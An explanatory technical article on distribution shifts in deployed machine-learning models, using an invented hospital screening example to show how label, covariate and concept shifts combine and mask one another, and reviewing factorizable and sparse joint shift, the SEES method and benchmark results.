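# Detecting and Classifying Simultaneous Distribution Shifts in Deployed AI Models

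## Distribution shifts and the monitors that look for them

Machine-learning models use patterns in old cases to make predictions about new ones. Once a model is in use, the new cases often start to differ from the old ones. In a hospital, for example, the patients may get older, the hospital may buy different equipment, or a medical body may redefine a diagnosis. This difference is called a distribution shift. Many operators therefore use a monitor, a procedure that tracks the model's inputs, outputs or errors and raises an alarm when they change.

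Data can change in several ways at once. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a hypothetical model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Its developers train it on high-resolution 3-tesla scans of mostly older patients. A clinic then uses it on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla scanners, with patients of other ages. The clinic's data differ from the training data in image quality, typical brain size and the mix of tumour types.

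An alarm that only indicates that the data changed is not much use to the clinic's engineers here, because they need to know which changes occurred. Adjusting the images to look like 3-tesla scans addresses only the change in scanner, and the change in the mix of tumours needs a separate adjustment.

### Three shifts from two factorisations

Write X for a model's input (a scan, a set of blood values, a message) and Y for its label, the correct answer. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pairing of input and label. It factors in two equivalent ways:

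P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each input is, and P(Y|X) is the rule linking inputs to labels: given this scan, how probable is disease? P(Y) is the mix of labels, such as the share of patients who are ill, and P(X|Y) is what cases with a given label look like. A distribution shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between deployment and the reference data, the sample that the operator took when the model was known to work. Three kinds have standard names:

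- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients that receives older ones.
- Label shift, or prevalence shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Flu becomes more common in winter, but a flu case looks the way it did in summer.
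- Concept shift: P(Y|X), the rule itself, changes. A new tax law can change which taxpayers count as compliant even if the taxpayers do nothing differently, to take a case from Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. Research on data streams calls this real drift.

Some definitions of concept shift also require P(X) to stay fixed, a case Webb and colleagues call pure class drift. The terminology is inconsistent. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) uses "prior probability shift" as a synonym for label shift, while Webb and colleagues list it as a common name for a change in P(Y|X). The formulas are a safer guide than the names, but they also need care. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) gives the label-shift condition as a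 fixed P(Y|X), though the prevalence correction it uses depends on a fixed P(X|Y).

### Why the types overlap

The three names sound like three separate events. They aren't, and Bayes' rule shows why:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the example of a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose 1% of patients have pneumonia, 80% of those patients cough, and 10% of everyone else coughs (these numbers are made up). Then 10.7% of all patients cough, and about 7.5% of the coughers have pneumonia.

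Now an epidemic raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 10%. As before, 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, and 10% of those without it do. This is a pure label shift, but it also changes P(X), because 17% of all patients now cough, and P(Y|X), because 47% of those who cough now have pneumonia. Someone who tracked only the inputs, or only the rule, would therefore correctly report a change.

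Nearly every label shift also changes P(X), because P(X) is the sum of the classes' input distributions, weighted by P(Y). The exception is when the classes have identical input distributions, in which case no model could tell them apart. Webb and colleagues also point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) does.

González and colleagues describe one exception, in which the input values of two classes never overlap. Any input in the sick range then means "sick" whatever the prevalence, so P(Y|X) stays the same when P(Y) changes. This change meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. To distinguish the two, they require P(X|Y) to change in a covariate shift.

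So a shift's name is best read as an assumption about what stayed fixed, not a list of what changed. Counting the changes doesn't work as a way to classify a shift either, because the count depends on how the joint distribution is factorised. The epidemic is one change in P(Y)P(X|Y) but two in P(X)P(Y|X).

A compound shift is two or more shifts present in the same deployment data; papers also call it mixed, joint or concurrent shift. Taken literally, the definitions above almost rule out a compound of label shift and covariate shift. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

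P(X|Y) / P(Y|X) = P(X) / P(Y)

If both conditionals on the left stay fixed, the ratio on the right stays fixed for every pair of input and label. As long as every input can occur with every label, P(X) and P(Y) must then also stay fixed, so nothing has shifted. A compound of the two shifts therefore has to violate both "stays the same" clauses. The sensible reading is that two processes acted on the data, each of which would have caused a clean shift by itself.

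Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a medical case in which an epidemic changes how many people have a disease while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Neither the label-shift nor the covariate-shift assumption holds in this case. Butler and colleagues write that joint shifts are "more common than not" in healthcare, which seems plausible, though they give no count.

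Much of the research assumes that only one shift happens at a time, mostly because methods need some part of the data distribution to stay fixed. González and colleagues, for example, exclude concept shifts in which P(X) also changes. They argue that none of the four distributions would then be invariant, which would make the problem essentially unlearnable.

Scanner changes are hard to classify even when they occur alone. Roschewitz and colleagues treat them as covariate shift because the images look different. Butler and colleagues use different imaging equipment as their example of P(X|Y) changing while P(Y) stays the same. If a new machine makes every image brighter, a given brightness no longer indicates the same label, so strictly speaking P(Y|X) has changed as well. Calling this covariate shift is a convention, and it affects the choice of repair.

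### Which repair suits which shift

Detection means deciding whether any shift has occurred, and identification means deciding which type or types have occurred. An operator can detect a shift without identifying its type, but can't choose a repair from detection alone.

Label shift takes the least work to repair, because recalibration requires no retraining or new labels. Suppose the clinic flags everyone who coughs, and the flagged share rises to 17%. The classifier's known hit rate is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%, so a standard correction that González and colleagues describe gives the new prevalence as (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10. Lipton and colleagues do the same for many classes, using the classifier's confusion matrix, which shows how often it predicts each class for cases of each true class. The operator then multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of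 new to old prevalence for that class and rescales the results to sum to one. A cougher's predicted probability rises from 7.5% to 47%, which is the correct value.

All of this assumes that the 80% and 10% figures still hold. A new scanner can change both, and can change the flagged share just as an epidemic would.

Under covariate shift, a model that captured P(Y|X) well remains valid for the new population if P(Y|X) really is unchanged, as Castro and colleagues note. A model too simple to fit P(Y|X) everywhere may do worse on the new population, because it fits best where the training data were dense. Developers usually correct for this by reweighting, which means retraining on the old data with each example weighted by how much more common its input has become. Reweighting cannot help with inputs that the training data never contained.

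If the measurement changed but the people did not, the better repair is to correct the input. For images, that means resampling to a common resolution, normalising intensities, or harmonisation, which transforms images from one device to resemble those from another. Butler and colleagues give a fictional example in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input distributions differ and try reweighting, which helps little. The hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different data at each site, and the correct repair was to calibrate the measurements.

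Concept shift takes the most work to fix. Developers can't learn the new relationship between inputs and labels from unlabelled inputs, so they need fresh labels and usually have to retrain the model. When two sites label the same image differently, Castro and colleagues expect that someone will have to recalibrate or partly redo the annotations, which they describe as tedious.

Correcting for the wrong type of shift can be worse than making no correction. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that applying a label-shift correction to a covariate shift may drastically degrade a model's calibration, the match between its predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Harmonisation fails when the shift is a change in prevalence.

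### Changes that do no harm

Some shifts need no repair. A shift is harmful if it lowers the deployed model's accuracy, or raises its risk, by more than a set tolerance. Risk is the expected value of a loss the operator chooses, such as one that penalizes errors or badly calibrated probabilities. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if the risk in deployment exceeds the risk on the reference data by more than a tolerance ε. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines harm as excess risk over a nominal level.

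One of Podkopaev and Ramdas's illustrations makes the gap between change and harm concrete. Two classes form round clouds centred at −2 and +2 along one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. That is a large label shift. A classifier that splits the clouds at the midpoint gets about 2.3% of each class wrong, so its overall error rate is 2.3% before the shift and 2.3% after it. (Probabilities calibrated to the old mix would now be off, so an operator who cares about calibration might still call the shift harmful.)

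Podkopaev and Ramdas conclude that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, rather than covariate shifts from label shifts. This seems right for deciding whether to alert someone, but for the reasons above, it doesn't settle what that person should do next. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates tests for changes in the data from tests for whether performance has dropped by more than a clinically meaningful amount. The performance tests need correct labels from after deployment, which may arrive late or never in a hospital. Average accuracy can also hide a decline in one group of patients.

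### The parts of a monitor

Most monitors follow the same recipe:

1. Keep the reference data.
2. Collect a window of recent cases, such as yesterday's patients or the last 500 inputs. Short windows are noisy, and long ones delay the alarm.
3. Compute a statistic, one number that measures how far the window differs from the reference.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds a threshold.

Two samples from the same distribution always differ a little, so the threshold has to allow for chance. The operator picks a false-alarm rate, usually 5%, which is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. A permutation test is one way to find the matching threshold. It pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits the pool at random and recomputes the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap as large as the real one, the monitor raises an alarm. The lack of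 an alarm doesn't prove that nothing changed, since the window may be too small to reveal a change.

A procedure like this, which tests whether two samples come from the same distribution, is called a two-sample test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one variable at a time. For every value of the variable, it compares the fraction of each sample that lies at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two fractions.

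Maximum mean discrepancy compares many variables together. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two data points are. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the distance between the averages of the two distributions after the kernel has mapped them into a feature space. In practice, the squared statistic is the average similarity between pairs within the reference sample, plus the average similarity between pairs within the new sample, minus twice the average similarity across pairs with one point from each. These terms roughly cancel if the samples come from the same distribution, but if the distributions differ, points resemble their own sample more than the other one and the result is positive.

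Neither test works well on raw images, which have thousands of pixels, so monitors compress the data first. An output-based test, also called black-box shift detection, compares the model's predicted probabilities. Lipton and colleagues justify this approach for label shift, where each class still looks the same, so the model's predictions within each class keep their old distribution. The overall distribution of predictions is then the sum of these per-class distributions, weighted by the class shares. If the confusion matrix is invertible, different class shares always produce different sums. The distribution of predictions therefore changes exactly when P(Y) does, provided that label shift is the only kind of shift present.

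In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) turned the idea into a general detector that applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the predicted probability of each class. A feature-based test instead compares numerical representations of the inputs, typically a neural network's internal activations, often using maximum mean discrepancy. Both tests compress the inputs, and any compression can hide a shift by staying the same when the inputs change. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are trivial to construct, but guess that they are rare when nobody is trying to fool the monitor.

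Another monitor, the domain classifier, is a second model that the operator trains to tell reference cases from new ones. The operator trains it on half the data and tests it on the other half. With equal numbers of reference and new cases, accuracy clearly above 50% means the two groups differ. The classifier also picks out the cases most typical of the new data, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label those to see whether the deployed model gets them wrong. The drawback is that the operator has to train a new classifier for each new window.

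Error-stream detectors need labels because they track the deployed model's mistakes as the correct answers come in. Many issue a warning at one error level and a full alarm at a higher one. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) pairs tests on features with changes in P(X) and tests on prediction errors with changes in P(Y|X). This pairing is a fine rule of thumb, but it doesn't establish which distribution changed. A run of unusually hard cases raises the error rate even when P(Y|X) stays the same, and the error rate stays flat if a change in P(Y|X) makes as many predictions newly right as newly wrong.

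### False alarms add up

Monitors run many tests, and a 5% false-alarm rate applies to each one. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulates 30 days of monitoring on a dataset with 14 input features. Testing each feature daily would take 420 tests, and at a 5% rate the operator should expect 21 false alarms in a month without any shift. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is about 51%, and people learn to ignore a monitor that raises false alarms this often.

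The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 14 tests a day, each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/14, or about 0.0036. This keeps the chance of any false alarm that day to at most 5%, even if the features are correlated. If the chance is 5% each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is nearly 79%. Limiting it to 5% for the whole month requires a threshold of 0.05/420, or about 0.00012, but tests with stricter thresholds miss more small shifts.

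A deployment with no end date has no fixed number of checks, so the allowed false-alarm probability cannot be divided equally among them. Podkopaev and Ramdas discuss a workaround that gives each check a share proportional to one over the square of its number. If the total is 5%, the first check gets about 3% and the tenth about 0.03%. They object that this is needlessly conservative when each check reuses data from earlier ones, because the correction does not account for the overlap. Sequential tests avoid this problem and remain valid however often the operator checks.

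Identifying the type of shift requires more tests. An output-based monitor on a ten-class model already runs ten Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests per window. Adding one feature-based test, to catch changes that the outputs don't reflect, lowers the significance threshold for each test from 0.005 to about 0.0045. Covering several patient groups or adding an error stream lowers it further. An operator who adds tests to identify shifts can therefore miss a small shift that one well-chosen test would have caught on the same data.

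## A screening classifier whose patients and scanner change together

This example and its numbers are invented. A hospital uses a classifier to screen scans for a disease that 10% of its patients have. The classifier flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 sick ones and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so the flag rate is 18%. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who are sick, is 50%.

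One month the flag rate rises to 26%. Biopsy results take weeks, so nobody knows yet which patients are sick. Three different events could have caused the rise:

- An epidemic doubled the prevalence to 20%, and the classifier works as before.
- The prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner raised the false-positive rate to about 18.9%.
- Both happened on a smaller scale. The prevalence is 15% and the false-positive rate is about 14.7%.

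Per 1,000 patients, the outcomes are:

| | Sick | Sick and flagged | Healthy but flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| Epidemic only | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 90% |
| Scanner only | 100 | 90 | 170 | 35% | 82% |
| Both | 150 | 135 | 125 | 52% | 86% |

The label-shift correction now gives a prevalence of (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20. The flag rate is the only new number in this formula, so the result is 20% in all three cases, but it is correct only for the epidemic. If the scanner is the cause, the correction would lead the hospital to raise its estimate of a flagged patient's chance of disease from 50% to 69%, when the true chance has fallen to 35%.

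The problem is that there is one equation and more than one unknown:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Even if the sensitivity is still 90%, a flag rate of 26% is consistent with any prevalence from 0% to about 29%, depending on the false-positive rate. If the new scanner also changed the sensitivity, more combinations of prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate are possible.

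An engineer who took the rise for covariate shift might naturally assume that 50% of flagged patients and 1.2% of unflagged ones are still sick, which gives a prevalence of 0.26 × 0.50 + 0.74 × 0.012, or about 14%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that this assumption usually fails even when the shift is a covariate shift. P(Y|X) may be the same for every scan, but the share of flagged patients who are sick also depends on which scans are flagged. If the extra flagged patients are mostly borderline cases, fewer than half of all flagged patients will be sick.

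Tasche illustrates this with two bell-shaped classes on one axis, where 30% of the old cases are positive and the new inputs lie much further towards the positive side. With a cut-off halfway between the class averages, the shortcut puts the new prevalence at about 56%, but the true figure is about 76%. This problem doesn't arise under label shift, because the classifier still flags the same share of each class.

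### Changes that cancel out

Suppose the prevalence halves to 5% in the same month that the new scanner arrives, and the scanner raises the false-positive rate to about 14.2%. Out of 1,000 patients, the classifier flags 45 of the 50 sick ones and 135 of the 950 healthy ones. The total is 180 flags, the same as before, but precision has fallen from 50% to 25% and accuracy from 90% to 86%. The label-shift correction still estimates the prevalence at its old value of 10%.

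This is masking, in which two changes push a statistic in opposite directions and the monitor that tracks it misses both. Alone, the fall in prevalence would lower the flag rate to 14%, and the scanner change would raise it to about 21.8%. A test that compares the flag rate among 1,000 new patients with the old 18%, at a 5% false-alarm rate, would detect the fall in prevalence about 93% of the time and the scanner change about 86% of the time. When both happen together, it raises an alarm 5% of the time, as it would if nothing had changed. A larger window doesn't help, because the overall flag rate hasn't changed.

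The changes would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but approximate cancellation can also hide a drop in precision. If the scanner raised the false-positive rate to only 13%, the flag rate would be about 16.9%, and the test would detect a change about 15% of the time, even though precision would fall to 27%.

### What scores and other inputs add

A flag is a crude summary, and most classifiers also produce a score. Suppose the hospital sorts scores into three bands and flags everyone in the medium and high bands. Among sick patients, 10% score low, 30% medium and 60% high. Among healthy patients, the shares are 90%, 8% and 2%. Suppose also that the new scanner's extra false positives all land in the medium band. The three explanations for the 26% flag rate then predict different scores:

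| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 82.0% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Epidemic only | 74.0% | 12.4% | 13.6% |
| Scanner only | 74.0% | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Both | 74.0% | 15.3% | 10.7% |

If a pure label shift, such as an epidemic, raised the flag rate to 26%, it would also put 13.6% of patients in the high band. If only 7.8% are there, the engineers can use the full scores to rule out that explanation, even though it fits the flag rate perfectly.

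But they can't always do this. Suppose the scanner instead produces an artefact in one of every nine healthy patients, making their scans indistinguishable from those of sick patients. The false-positive rate is again 18.9%, but now 20% of all scans look like scans of sick patients, as they would in the epidemic. The score bands match the epidemic's exactly, and so does every other statistic computed from the scans.

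An input that the scanner doesn't affect can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a blood marker is positive in 70% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and is unrelated to the scan among patients with the same disease status. The marker used to be positive in 25% of all patients. The epidemic alone would raise that to 30%, the scanner alone would leave it at 25%, and both changes together would raise it to 27.5%. In the masked case it would fall to 22.5%, which could raise an alarm. The engineers can calculate the prevalence from the marker, then put it into the flag-rate equation to get the new false-positive rate.

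This assumes that the marker itself hasn't changed. Suppose the scanner is the only cause, so that the flag rate is 26% and the marker rate is 25%. Every combination of flag and marker would occur just as often if the prevalence had doubled and the marker had become positive in only 45% of sick patients, perhaps because of a mutation. The engineers could learn from a maintenance log that the scanner changed and the laboratory didn't, but they can't learn this from the two inputs alone.

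Scanner serial numbers help less, because they show that the equipment changed but not whether the change affected the false-positive rate or whether the prevalence changed too. They are more useful for comparing the scanners side by side. If the hospital randomly assigns patients to the old and new scanners during the same weeks, the prevalence is the same on both, so any lasting gap in flag rates must come from the scanners.

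### The limit for monitors without labels

The artefact also shows why no statistical method can remove the problem. In the masked case, prevalence falls to 5%. If one in 19 healthy patients now gets a scan that looks like a sick patient's, those patients make up another 5% of the total, and the share of sick-looking scans returns to 10%. P(X) is then unchanged, but the probability of disease given any scan is half what it was.

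The general argument has three steps:

1. A monitor without labels computes its result from the reference data and the new inputs. The classifier's predictions, confidence and internal activations add no information about the labels, because the classifier computes them all from the inputs.
2. If P(X) is unchanged, the new inputs have the same distribution whatever happened to P(Y|X).
3. The monitor's results therefore also have the same distribution, and its chance of raising an alarm equals its false-alarm rate.

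Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) make this argument about accuracy estimates in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. When the inputs haven't changed, a method that uses only inputs should estimate that accuracy hasn't changed, but it could have changed by any amount. In the hospital, accuracy is 90% if nothing happened and 86% in the masked case. Any method that gives the same estimate for both must be wrong by at least two percentage points in at least one of them.

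A monitor without labels can detect a change in P(X), but it can't always identify the cause. The epidemic and the one-in-nine artefact change P(X) in exactly the same way, so the monitor can't distinguish them.

A few labels can reveal the shifts in the masked case, which no number of unlabelled scans can do. If doctors follow up 100 flagged patients, they should find about 25 who are sick instead of the usual 50, a gap far too large to be chance. The hospital would probably follow up these patients anyway, so the difficulty is waiting for the results.

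Without labels, the engineers have to assume something about what could have changed. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, relays a suggestion to base the assumption on the direction of causation. Label shift is the natural choice if the label causes the features, as a disease causes its signs on a scan, and covariate shift is the natural choice if the features cause the label. This is sensible advice for a single shift, but knowing that the disease causes the signs doesn't rule out a new scanner. Two weaker assumptions allow labels and inputs to shift together.

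### Factorizable joint shift

Write w(x,y) for the density ratio, which is how many times more common a pairing of input x and label y is in the new data than in the reference data. An unrestricted compound shift can give every pairing its own ratio. Under factorizable joint shift, which He, Yang and Wang proposed in 2021, the ratio is a product:

w(x,y) = g(x) h(y)

The factor g depends only on the input, and h depends only on the label. The shift is a label shift if g is constant and a covariate shift if h is constant.

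Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, proves that every factorizable joint shift amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, and credits Dong and colleagues with the original observation. The label shift reweights the reference data by h(y), rescaled so that the weights average one. This changes the mix of labels but not the distribution of inputs within each class. The covariate shift then reweights the result by g(x), again rescaled, to produce the new distribution. This changes the mix of inputs but leaves P(Y|X) as it was after the label shift. The shifts can also come in the opposite order.

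This precisely defines a compound of label shift and covariate shift as a sequence of steps, where each step involves only one type of shift relative to the step before.

For example, suppose an epidemic raises the hospital's prevalence to 15%, which brings the flag rate to 22% and precision to 61%. A nearby clinic then starts referring more patients with suspicious scans, and the flag rate climbs to 26%. The clinic selects on the scan alone, so a flagged patient is still 61% likely to be sick. But the extra referrals include more sick patients, so the covariate shift also changes the label mix, raising prevalence to about 17.4%.

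Under the product form, the odds of disease (the probability of being sick divided by the probability of being healthy) must change by the same factor for every input, because g(x) cancels. This is easy to check once labels arrive. Here the odds rise by a factor of 1.59 for both flagged and unflagged patients.

The new scanner fails this check. In the scanner-only case, the odds for flagged patients fall from 1 to 0.53, while the odds for unflagged patients rise by about 11%. Factorizable joint shift can describe two rounds of selection, one by disease and one by appearance, but not a scanner that makes healthy people look sick.

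Even when the assumption holds, the new inputs alone don't determine the prevalence. Tasche proves that with two classes, if no input determines the label with certainty, then for any prevalence strictly between 0% and 100%, some factorizable joint shift reproduces the distribution of the new inputs exactly. The hospital would need either the prevalence from another source, such as official statistics, or a further restriction on the shift.

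One such restriction, which Tasche analyses, is that the covariate shift must leave the label mix alone. (The referrals above would violate it.) An iterative procedure can then estimate the prevalence:

1. Start with a guess, such as the old prevalence.
2. Work out what the inputs would look like at that prevalence if each class looked the same as before.
3. Compare this with the actual inputs, and increase the share of any class whose typical inputs are more common than expected.
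4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

Tasche proves that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next. If the procedure converges and the restriction holds, the factor g accounts for any remaining mismatch.

The procedure can fit the score bands perfectly and still be badly wrong. From the scanner-only bands, it estimates a prevalence of about 15.5%, although the true figure is 10%. At 15.5%, about 11.4% of scores should be medium and 11.0% high, but the actual figures are 18.2% and 7.8%. The factor g removes this discrepancy completely, so the procedure attributes the data to an epidemic followed by a covariate shift. It puts precision at 54%, when the true figure is 35%.

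The factorizable joint shift assumption excludes some concept shifts. For two classes, Tasche shows that if P(X) and P(Y) both stay the same, the only factorizable joint shift is no shift at all, so the assumption rules out any change in P(Y|X).

### Sparse joint shift and SEES

Chen and colleagues introduced sparse joint shift, in which the label and at most m features may change together in any way. The remaining features must keep their old conditional distribution given the label and those m features. The density ratio therefore depends only on the label and the m shifted features.

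Their motivating case is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years after launch, more customers are leaving in some states and fewer in others, but among customers with the same state and outcome, the other features are distributed as before. This isn't a factorizable joint shift, because the odds of leaving rose in some states and fell in others. A sparse joint shift allows the odds to change in both directions, as long as state is the only feature that shifts. Label shift is the special case in which no features shift.

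This assumption makes recovery possible because the unshifted features still carry information about the label. Chen and colleagues prove that the new inputs determine the full joint distribution if a linear-independence condition holds. With two labels, the condition roughly means that the unshifted features must still help tell the labels apart once the shifted features are known. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) gives a more intuitive version, in which the classifier's confusion matrix must be invertible at each value of the shifted features. If age is the shifted feature, the engineers can apply the label-shift correction separately to older and younger patients.

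The approach fails if the shifted features contain all the information about the label, because the other features then add nothing. It also fails if too many features shift. Chen and colleagues' condition cannot hold in general when more than half of the features may have changed, and even exactly half can be too many, as with the hospital's flag and blood marker. One of these two inputs changed, but the data fit either possibility equally well. A third informative input could show which one changed, provided that only one of the three had.

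A measurement change can violate the sparse joint shift assumption even when it affects only one feature. Suppose a recalibrated device adds 5 to every blood-pressure reading. A patient whose reading is now 140 would have measured 135 before, and has the weight and heart rate typical of someone at 135. If those features are related to blood pressure among patients with the same diagnosis, their distribution given the reading and diagnosis has changed, which the assumption rules out. Sparse joint shift therefore fits changes in the patient population better than changes in measurement.

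Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, estimates how much accuracy has changed and identifies the features responsible. It reweights the labelled reference data so that its inputs resemble the new inputs, while restricting or penalising the number of features the weights depend on. It then estimates the new accuracy by applying these weights to the model's known successes and errors on the reference data. The version for discrete features, SEES-d, tries different sets of features and solves a linear regression for each. If the assumptions hold and there is enough data, it finds the right set with high probability. The version for continuous features, SEES-c, solves a single convex optimisation problem, which can be faster but lacks that guarantee.

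The main SEES-d case study used Israeli COVID-19 test records to simulate a variant that hits older people harder. In the reference data, 40% of both older and younger people tested positive. In the new data, 80% of older people and 50% of younger people did. The overall distribution of most features changed in the new data, but that of age did not, so a monitor that tested each feature separately would have flagged most features and missed age. SEES-d correctly identified age as the feature behind the shift.

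The model's accuracy had changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES-d estimated the change at 16.7 points and SEES-c at 18.4. Of the two single-shift methods, BBSE, the label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues, overestimated the change at 26.3 points, and KLIEP, a reweighting method for covariate shift, underestimated it at 1.6.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on each type of shift in the COVID-19 data. They report squared errors, and taking square roots gives these typical errors in percentage points:

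| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| BBSE | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |

BBSE and KLIEP each perform well under the shift they assume but poorly under the compound shift. In the simulations, larger samples reduced the errors of both SEES versions but barely changed those of BBSE and KLIEP, as one would expect when the error comes from a wrong assumption rather than from chance.

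However, the case study probably makes SEES-d look more accurate than it is. Its estimate was only 1.2 percentage points off, but over 200 repeated runs its estimates had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points (a variance of 0.0033, which the researchers describe as small). SEES-c's estimates varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

The simulated shifts were also sparse by design, so the tests on real shifts are more informative. Chen and colleagues used US census data to predict employment and income across states, and insurance coverage in Iowa across years. With gradient-boosted trees, a standard model for tabular data, SEES-c had typical errors of 2.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points on the three tasks, compared with 5.2, 3.0 and 2.1 for BBSE and 5.2, 3.4 and 5.0 for KLIEP. The paper's headline figure, an error reduction of up to 66%, compares SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance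 task. On the same task, SEES-c reduced error by about 19% compared with BBSE, and SEES-d did slightly worse than BBSE. These results are still good evidence that the method helps on real data, but the gains are much smaller than in the simulations.

The user also has to tell SEES-d how many features have shifted. When three had, settings from two to five made little difference, but the error grew at more extreme settings. A user who doesn't know whether the shift is sparse can't find out from the fit. Tasche points out that a better fit to the new inputs doesn't make one set of shifted features more appropriate than another, since an ordinary covariate shift that involves every feature would fit exactly. Preferring fewer shifted features rules out that trivial answer, but the simplest explanation that fits may still be false. With the one-in-nine artefact, the hospital's scans fit an epidemic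 perfectly without any shifted features, so a method that prefers sparse explanations would report a prevalence of 20%, and the hospital would keep using the scanner.

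## Benchmarks that combine shifts on purpose

Benchmark designers know what changed in the data because they made the changes themselves, unlike the hospital's engineers, who couldn't distinguish an epidemic from a faulty scanner. For example, the designers can remove a class from a test set, rotate the remaining images, and see how a monitor responds to each change alone and to both together.

The results depend heavily on how a benchmark defines success, so a monitor can do well by one standard and badly by another. Some benchmarks give a monitor credit for any alarm about a changed batch. Others measure how much accuracy a model loses. Still others require a detector to flag unknown classes but accept known classes in an unfamiliar style.

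### Detecting a changed batch

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues tested their detectors on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They altered the test images in ten ways, drew samples of 10 to 10,000 images, and counted how often each detector raised an alarm. They calculated each detection rate from 30 runs, which covered two datasets, five random splits, and three proportions of altered data (10%, 50% and 100%).

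Two of the ten conditions combine a change in the images with a change in the label mix. The image change is a medium-strength mixture of rotation, sideways movement and zoom.

- Image change plus knockout: Rabanser and colleagues transformed half of the images in every run, and removed 10%, 50% or all of class 0 (zeros in MNIST, aeroplanes in CIFAR-10).
- Only class 0 plus image change: they removed the other nine classes entirely, and transformed 10%, 50% or all of what was left.

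Their best detector overall was the output-based test, which raised an alarm in these percentages of runs:

| Shift | 10 samples | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image change alone | 30 | 37 | 60 | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Knockout alone | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 40 | 70 |
| Image change plus knockout | 13 | 40 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Only class 0 plus image change | 67 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

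At 50 samples, the test detected the image change plus knockout 87% of the time, compared with 60% for the image change alone and 7% for the knockout alone. The knockout may have added nothing to the combined rate, so these results don't establish that the two shifts reinforce each other. The 60% is an average that includes runs with only 10% of images transformed, while the combined condition always transformed 50%. If the test missed all of the 10% runs, it must have detected 90% of the others, slightly above the 87% for the combination.

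A feature-based test gave a similar result. Rabanser and colleagues compressed the images with an untrained neural network and compared them using maximum mean discrepancy. With 50 samples, this test detected the image change alone and the image change plus knockout in 37% of runs each. In larger samples it detected the combination more often, in 87% of runs against 70% at 1,000 samples, but the image changes in the two conditions again differed in size.

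A simpler explanation for the near-perfect results on "only class 0" is that the label shift is so large that it is easy to detect even without the rotated images. One way to measure label shift is to take half the sum of the absolute changes in class shares. With ten equal classes, removing a tenth of class 0 gives a shift of less than 1%, removing all of it gives 10%, and keeping only class 0 gives 90%.

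### What the 2026 rerun adds

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reran the protocol with three tests: a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each pixel, the same test on 32 random combinations of pixels, and maximum mean discrepancy. On average, their detection rates came within about 3 to 5 percentage points of the published ones, so the original numbers hold up. (They left out the output-based test, the original winner.)

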